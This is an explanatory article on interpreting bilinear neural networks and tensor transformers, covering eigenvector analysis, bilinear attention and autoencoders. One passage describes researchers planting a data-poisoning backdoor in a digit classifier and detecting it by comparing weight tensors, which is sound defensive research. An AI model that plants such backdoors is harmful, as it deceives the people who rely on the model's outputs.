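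The 2024 paper applied this to a one-layer model with 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Pearce and colleagues listed the strongest interactions behind quotation marks. For one attention head, 99 of the top 100 paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon.

They also decomposed the output direction for "swim". At first the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, which made the eigenvectors more specific. One responded to aquatic animals as the subject. A strong negative eigenvector lowered the score for "swim" when related words had already appeared, possibly to correct a crude prediction from the attention layer.

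### "Not good" and "not bad"

The most detailed example comes from a six-layer bilinear model with 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its feed-forward layers and studied two output features in layer 4, which they call the not-good and not-bad features. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the other raises the probability of negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". The two features write to the token's vector in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

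The not-good feature is active in sentences such as one where a mother tells her daughter to stay away from a ladder because it was "not safe". The story is about something bad, so a negative word would be likely without the "not". After "not", the model has to predict a positive word to keep the same meaning.

The 15 strongest interactions behind the feature fit this description. Input features for negative content, such as danger, failure and sad endings, interact strongly with input features for negation. Neither kind interacts much with itself, so neither can activate the not-good feature alone. A feature for positive content interacts with negation in the opposite direction. (The paper calls the main group of content features negative in one paragraph and positive in the next, but the example texts fit "negative".)

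The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal and opposite, as in the worked case of a single gate, and by the formula above they correspond to a product of two readings with a cosine similarity of −0.03. Suppose one reading is negative content and the other is negation, each with a strength of 1. Either one alone contributes about 0.31 through the positive eigenvector and −0.33 through the negative one, for a total of −0.02. Together they contribute 1.24, all through the positive eigenvector. If the content is positive instead, the total is −1.32, and the not-good feature stays off. The not-bad feature probably activates instead, because an autoencoder feature can't have a negative activation, so a second feature has to represent the opposite direction.

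Pearce and colleagues checked what the two readings mean by plotting known directions against the two eigenvectors. The difference between the output directions for "bad" and "good" fell among the content features, and the layer's input after a lone "not" fell among the negation features. As with any product, the matrix does not show which reading is the gate.

The two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.66 over all inputs and 0.76 over the inputs on which the feature is active. A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to 58% of the variation, and the rest comes from the other eigenvectors or from something this simple account leaves out. The paper also reports no intervention on the circuit. A direct test would be to remove the negation features from the layer's input and check whether the model still expects "safe" after "not", similar to the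 edits that Kamath and colleagues made to attention heads.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. It shows that a readable gate can exist in a trained language model, but not how common such gates are.

### How many eigenvectors does a feature need?

Pearce and colleagues ran a broader test on many output features in three models. One was the TinyStories model, and the other two, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They took a layer about two thirds of the way through each model and approximated each output feature's activation with its largest eigenvectors. With one eigenvector, the correlation between the approximate and actual activations averaged about 0.65. With two, it was above 0.75 for most features. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, eight had correlations between 0.72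 and 0.96, and the ninth had 0.46.

These results are encouraging, since a feature that depends on one or two eigenvectors out of hundreds is much easier to study. But the correlations include only inputs on which the feature is active, which favours the approximation, especially for gates. When the gate is shut and the signal is 4, for example, the positive eigenvector alone predicts an output of 4, but the true output is 0. Pearce and colleagues exclude inputs like this, on which the feature is inactive, because noise dominates the activations there. They acknowledge that the correlations for inactive features are generally lower.

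The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. The researchers trained five larger autoencoders on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and used two eigenvectors per feature:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

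The mean correlation more than tripled, even though the model's weights were the same throughout and the autoencoders reconstructed its activations almost equally well. One interpretation is that longer training finds the features the layer actually computes, and that these are simple. If so, the correlation could be a useful test of an autoencoder's quality. Either way, a low correlation may be due to the autoencoder rather than to a complicated layer.

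The main qualification to the claim that the method needs no data concerns the choice of output directions. In a shallow classifier, these are the classes, but in the middle of a language model, researchers must first find meaningful directions, which autoencoders learn from a dataset. The singular value decomposition avoids this step, but Pearce and colleagues demonstrated it only on digits and found its results no easier to interpret than those for single classes.

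### Eigenvectors that aren't features

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, so they can differ from a model's features, which often aren't. Suppose an output is the sum of the squares of two features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The eigenvectors are then the sum and the difference of the two directions, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. The decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector is one of the features.

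A single eigenvector can also have several meanings. Squaring removes the sign, so an eigenvector responds to two opposite patterns, which need not be related. One eigenvector for the digit 1 detects a 1 slanting one way with its positive part and the other way with its negative part. The top positive eigenvector for "swim" responds to "love to" and to putting on clothes, since "swim" is the start of "swimsuit".

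Pearce and colleagues expect this to be worse in larger language models, where each input contains only a few of the possible features. If two patterns never occur together, one eigenvector can represent both without confusion. They suggest applying dictionary learning to the tensor itself, which would allow directions that aren't perpendicular.

Groups of directions may be more reliable than single ones. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders whose features are quadratic, so researchers can study their geometry through the weights. The individual components differed between autoencoders, but the space they covered together was stable.

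Perpendicular components are more plausible in some kinds of mathematics. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, study tasks such as addition modulo 97, where the correct solution consists of separate waves of different frequencies. They prove that if a bilinear layer starts out aligned with the perpendicular components of the correct matrix, training changes the strength of each component independently. Removing one component should then leave the rest undisturbed. The proof assumes that training directly minimises the distance between the layer's matrix and the correct one. Language models are instead trained to predict words, and nobody knows of a correct matrix for a word such as "not".

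### Possible and actual interactions

The weights determine how strongly two features would interact if both were present, but not how often they occur together. In the TinyStories model, the autoencoder has 2,048 input features, which form about 2.1 million pairs for every output feature, counting each feature's pair with itself. Only 30 features are active on a given token, forming 465 pairs. A large entry in the matrix may therefore belong to two features that never occur together, while a small one may matter a great deal if both features are common and strongly active.

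The same gap affects which eigenvectors to keep. Keeping those with the largest eigenvalues approximates the matrix best, but approximates the output best only if inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Real activations are concentrated in a few directions, so an eigenvector with a modest eigenvalue can contribute more to the output than the top one.

The weights include interactions that the data never trigger, which is an advantage for some purposes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model to classify house-number digits, then added a backdoor by relabelling as 9 every training image with a small black diamond. The model's outputs on clean images before and after showed little sign of the change, but comparing the symmetric tensors revealed it and traced it to the output for 9.

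To explain ordinary behaviour, though, we need to know which features occur together. Sharkey anticipated this in 2023 and suggested starting with pairs of features that interact strongly in the weights and often appear together in the data.

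## Can whole networks be built from bilinear layers and still be understood?

The weights of a bilinear layer show which pairs of inputs it multiplies, but a language model has dozens of layers with attention between them. If every part were bilinear, this exact analysis could in principle cover the whole model. That would be useful only if such models perform well and the polynomial they compute is manageable.

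### The cost of removing the nonlinearity

In Shazeer's 2020 comparison of gated layers, the bilinear layer had a log-perplexity of 1.648, compared with 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, so it kept about 70% of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU. It also beat the original sigmoid-gated layer, which scored 1.663. After fine-tuning, the bilinear model had the most exact matches of the eight variants on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, it averaged 83.79, about the same as ReLU's 83.80. Shazeer fine-tuned each model only once and described the fine-tuning results as noisy.

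Shazeer jokingly credited the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence". *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) offers a partial explanation for functions of one variable. A ReLU layer approximates a curve with straight segments, and its error shrinks with the square of the number of units. A gated layer multiplies each segment by a second projection, which turns the segment into a piece of a parabola, and its error can shrink with the cube of the number of units. This argument doesn't extend to bilinear layers, because it depends on the ReLU gates to divide the curve into segments. With one input, a bilinear layer of any width computes a single parabola, so a bilinear network can fit more complicated curves only by stacking layers.

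In language models, which have many inputs, using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear layers reached the same loss as ordinary ones when trained for the same time, and a marginally higher loss when trained on the same data. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) put the bilinear transformers' data efficiency 6% lower.

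### Attention without softmax

Replacing the feed-forward layers isn't enough, because softmax isn't a polynomial. Bilinear attention drops the softmax and multiplies two attention scores, each with its own queries and keys:

Aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

If the two scores are 1 and 0.5, their product gives a weight of 0.5, and a value of 4 contributes 2 to the output. Unlike a softmax weight, this weight doesn't depend on any other token, so it expands exactly into products of features. But with 100 active features on each side, a single score has 10,000 terms, and the product of two scores has 100 million.

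The lack of competition also means that a bilinear head can't implement a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise to B", because it gives B the same weight whether or not A is present. Bilinear attention also tends to spread over more tokens.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, describes a further limit of bilinear attention. The attention weights form a matrix with one row and one column per token. With softmax, this matrix can have full rank, but in bilinear attention its rank can't exceed the square of the head's dimension. For a head with 128 dimensions, this limit matters only for texts with more than 16,384 tokens.

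The same structure makes bilinear attention cheaper on long texts. A program can add up the products of keys and values first and multiply by the queries afterwards, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the length of the text, not to its square. By a simple count, this saves work once the text has more tokens than the square of the head's dimension, again 16,384. (Riggs gives a threshold of 1,600 tokens, which doesn't fit this count.)

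### A test at 500 million parameters

Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of feed-forward layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model, which Riggs calls a tensor transformer, needed about 4% more batches than the standard one.

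Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The comparison is uncertain because bilinear attention has a second set of query and key matrices, which added about 10% to the parameters, and because Riggs assumed that both kinds of attention took equal time per step, although softmax attention ran much faster with its highly optimised code. The tensor models also normalised their queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so a small part of each model falls outside the exact analysis.

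Smaller models, around the size of GPT-2 small, did much worse with the tensor variants. Riggs thinks the more likely reason is that the training code had been tuned for softmax attention at that size, rather than that the disadvantage shrinks with scale. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the larger model has less than a five-thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

### Depth multiplies the degree

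A bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree two. If the first layer computes g·s and the second squares the result, the output is g²s², which has degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers can reach degree 2ᴸ. Bilinear attention has degree five, since it multiplies two scores of degree two by a value. A transformer block with both kinds of layer therefore multiplies the degree by ten, and twelve blocks, the depth of GPT-2 small, could reach degree 10¹².

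Such a polynomial is too large to write out. Even for three bilinear layers with 256 dimensions plus a constant input, the full tensor has about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries for each output. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different orders. Riggs expects that approach to fail on tensor transformers too, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

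Dooms and colleagues avoid writing out the tensor by working with the much smaller tensors of the individual layers. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that its output components are perpendicular and equally scaled, and pass the leftover factor on to the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. For each set of hidden dimensions, compute a Gram matrix, which records how much each pair of hidden directions contributes to the whole network's tensor. Its eigenvectors are the hidden directions, ranked by importance.
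3. Remove the least important directions.

Computation grows as L·h⁴ for L layers with h dimensions. For the example above, that is about 13 billion operations, which a single graphics card can do in seconds. The algorithm also has a bound on how much removing directions can change the tensor, but no bound on how much doing so can raise the model's loss.

### A three-layer network for house numbers

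Dooms and colleagues tested the algorithm on a three-layer network that classifies photographed house-number digits with about 85% accuracy. Removing 70% of the hidden dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it slightly.

Decomposing each layer separately gave between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the four connections between layers. Taking the rest of the network into account reduced this to between 2 and 13. Most of what a layer can compute therefore has little effect on the final answer, and analyzing that layer alone can't reveal this.

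The network was also simpler than its degree of eight suggests, behaving almost like a quadratic polynomial. In the first two layers, products with the constant input made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up their inputs, and nearly all of the gating happens in the third. This let the researchers trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they look like digits. Because the first two layers are mostly linear, the experiment provides little evidence about networks that rely on products at every layer, which Dooms and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret.

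Some explanations were still long. For one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the feature with the largest positive effect favoured 9. The network classified the image as a 3 only because many small negative effects together lowered the score for 9.

The abstract describes the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but the measurements show a gap of about two percentage points:

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
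|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Four bilinear layers did about as well as two ReLU layers. The extension to convolutional networks and transformers is a work in progress, according to the project's website, CompInterp (2025).

### Comparing two networks by their weights

Layer-by-layer calculation also makes it possible to compare whole networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define the tensor similarity of two polynomial networks A and B as the cosine similarity of their tensors, after removing the parts that don't affect the output. In their preferred version this equals

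similarity = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E‖A(x)‖² · E‖B(x)‖²)

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. For polynomials, this average follows from the weights, so the calculation needs no data. The similarity is 1 if and only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

The product g·s and the sum 2g + s/4 have a tensor similarity of 0, even though they have the same Shapley values at g = 0.5 and s = 4. The similarity between g·s and s + g·s, a gate that is open by default, is 0.71.

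The guarantee is weaker for networks with several layers. Removing all the irrelevant parts would require writing out the full tensor, so the published algorithm removes them one layer at a time. Suppose one network computes ab and cd in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes ac and bd and multiplies those. Both output abcd, but the algorithm gives them a similarity of 0. Two deep networks with a similarity of 1 still compute the same function up to scale, but networks with a low similarity may do so too.

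The main test was the backdoor in a digit classifier, where a small black diamond makes the model answer 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of the images with the diamond, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after they added it. For each measure, they subtracted the average similarity across the two phases from the average similarity within a phase, so a larger gap means a clearer signal:

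| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity gave a clearer signal than any other measure that doesn't require knowing the trigger. But it needs a checkpoint from before the attack, so someone who receives only the finished model can't use it. It also detects harmless changes, and it doesn't reveal what the trigger looks like. The classifier had only one bilinear layer, so the weaker guarantee for deep networks didn't matter here.

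Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so tensor similarity could be misleading. In a toy task with nine kinds of input, it correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them. For the ninth, one of four inputs was always −10, so many weights never affected the answer, and the correlation fell to 0.61. Many possible inputs to a language model never occur in text, so the ninth result may matter more for language models than the other eight.

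The language test used a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers. Fewer than 800,000 of its 2.9 million parameters were in the attention layers. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. How well the model had learned common word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which is consistent with later phases. The test doesn't establish what changed inside the model at each transition.

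### Converting a SwiGLU model

Existing models have SwiGLU layers, which differ from bilinear ones by a single nonlinearity. One option is to remove that nonlinearity and retrain, as Pearce and colleagues did with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They used an adjustable version of Swish, z·σ(βz), which is the ordinary function at β = 1 and the linear function z/2 at β = 0. In the 2024 version of their work, setting β to zero at once and lowering it gradually led to the same final loss. The 2025 paper reports that after fine-tuning on 400 million tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the original model's, which corresponds to a perplexity about 5% higher.

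The conversion reduces performance only slightly and needs only a short retraining. But it produces a different model, whose layers may not work as they did before even if its loss is similar. A circuit found in the converted model would have to be tested in the original. The conversion also left softmax attention in place, so the method can analyse each feed-forward layer exactly, but not the whole model.

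### Approximating the layer instead

The other option is to keep the model and approximate its layers. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that best fits a gated or ungated feed-forward layer when the inputs are Gaussian. In the paper's experiment, a quadratic explained more than 95% of the variation in the outputs of a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, measured on artificial inputs that imitate the digits.

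The approximation also captured what the network relied on. Belrose and Rigg applied a singular value decomposition to a linear version and got ten directions in the images, ranked by how strongly they affect the outputs. Removing the top four from every image cut the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten cut it to near chance, although people could still read the digits.

Belrose and Rigg didn't test a SwiGLU layer, but the error for one unit is easy to work out. Suppose the gate's projection z and the signal u are independent standard Gaussians. The best quadratic approximation to Swish(z)·u is then

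0.21·u + 0.5·z·u

and it explains about 82% of the variation. If z varies twice as much, this falls to 78%. The approximation is fair near the middle, where a projection of 0.74 gives a gate of 0.58 instead of 0.5. It is poor for a firmly shut gate: at z = −3 it gives −1.29 instead of −0.14, so a signal that should be almost blocked passes through with its sign reversed. In a whole layer, the errors of different units may add up or cancel.

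A higher-degree polynomial would fit better, but Belrose and Rigg consider degree two the practical limit for wide layers. Even for the digits, an exact calculation with realistic inputs was too large, so they started from a simpler solution and refined it by training.

SwiGLU units can also compute a product exactly if they come in mirrored pairs. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves this for squares, and the same argument works for any product. If one unit has projection z and signal u and its partner has −z and −u, their sum is

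Swish(z)·u + Swish(−z)·(−u) = z·u·[σ(z) + σ(−z)] = z·u

because the two sigmoids always add up to one. With z = 0.74 and u = 4, the units contribute 2.00 and 0.96, which add up to 2.96. A SwiGLU layer with twice as many units can therefore reproduce any bilinear layer. The proof doesn't tell us how often trained models contain such pairs, but anyone with the weights could look for them.

### Quadratic features for ordinary models

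Bilinear autoencoders leave the model unchanged and use products in the tool that interprets it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes a token's vector x as a sum of directions. The autoencoder in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) instead describes the products of all pairs of entries in x. Each feature has a matrix W, and its activation is xᵀWx, the same form as the output of a bilinear layer. A vector with 1,000 entries has a million such products, but the autoencoder can be trained without writing them all out by rearranging the error formula.

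Quadratic features can represent shapes that a single direction can't, such as a circle. In the 2025 study, one feature arranged the first digits of years in a ring, and another captured negated verbs. A feature can also represent a gate multiplied by a signal, because such a product is a difference of two squares.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three versions of the autoencoder on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 800 million parameters. In the simplest, each feature is the square of one direction. In the second, features combine several squares from a shared list. The third has no such restriction. Reconstruction improved with each version, but the unrestricted features used so many dimensions that they were hard to interpret. Five dimensions were enough to describe most features of the second version. One such feature is positive on "for example" and "for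 instance" and negative on other uses of "for". Another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next.

Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activations agreed on 15% to 50% of individual features, but on more than 90% of the space the features covered together. The researchers haven't yet tested whether changing a feature changes the model's output. A feature for g·s would show that the gate and the signal vary together in the activations, but not that any layer of Qwen multiplies them.

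### The case for small models

Riggs doubts that companies would use tensor transformers for their most capable models if they needed, say, 50% more training. The case for them rests on tasks where failure has serious consequences. An unreliable model is good enough for writing mathematical proofs, since a computer can check them, but not for driving a car. For tasks like driving, Riggs proposes small, specialised tensor models that people could understand thoroughly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that even if tensor models never match standard ones, they are useful for developing interpretability methods, because their exact algebra allows stricter tests.

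Both arguments depend on someone being able to interpret a tensor model of useful size, and nobody has yet shown that they can. Riggs wrote in 2026 that he could not yet interpret even one the size of GPT-2 small, and that a single language task and some toy algorithms were still very hard to reverse-engineer. Only about four or five people were working on the problem full time, so slow progress isn't strong evidence that it can't be solved. But these models are hard to interpret even though they have no Swish or softmax, so removing the nonlinearities from a standard model would not be enough to make it understandable.
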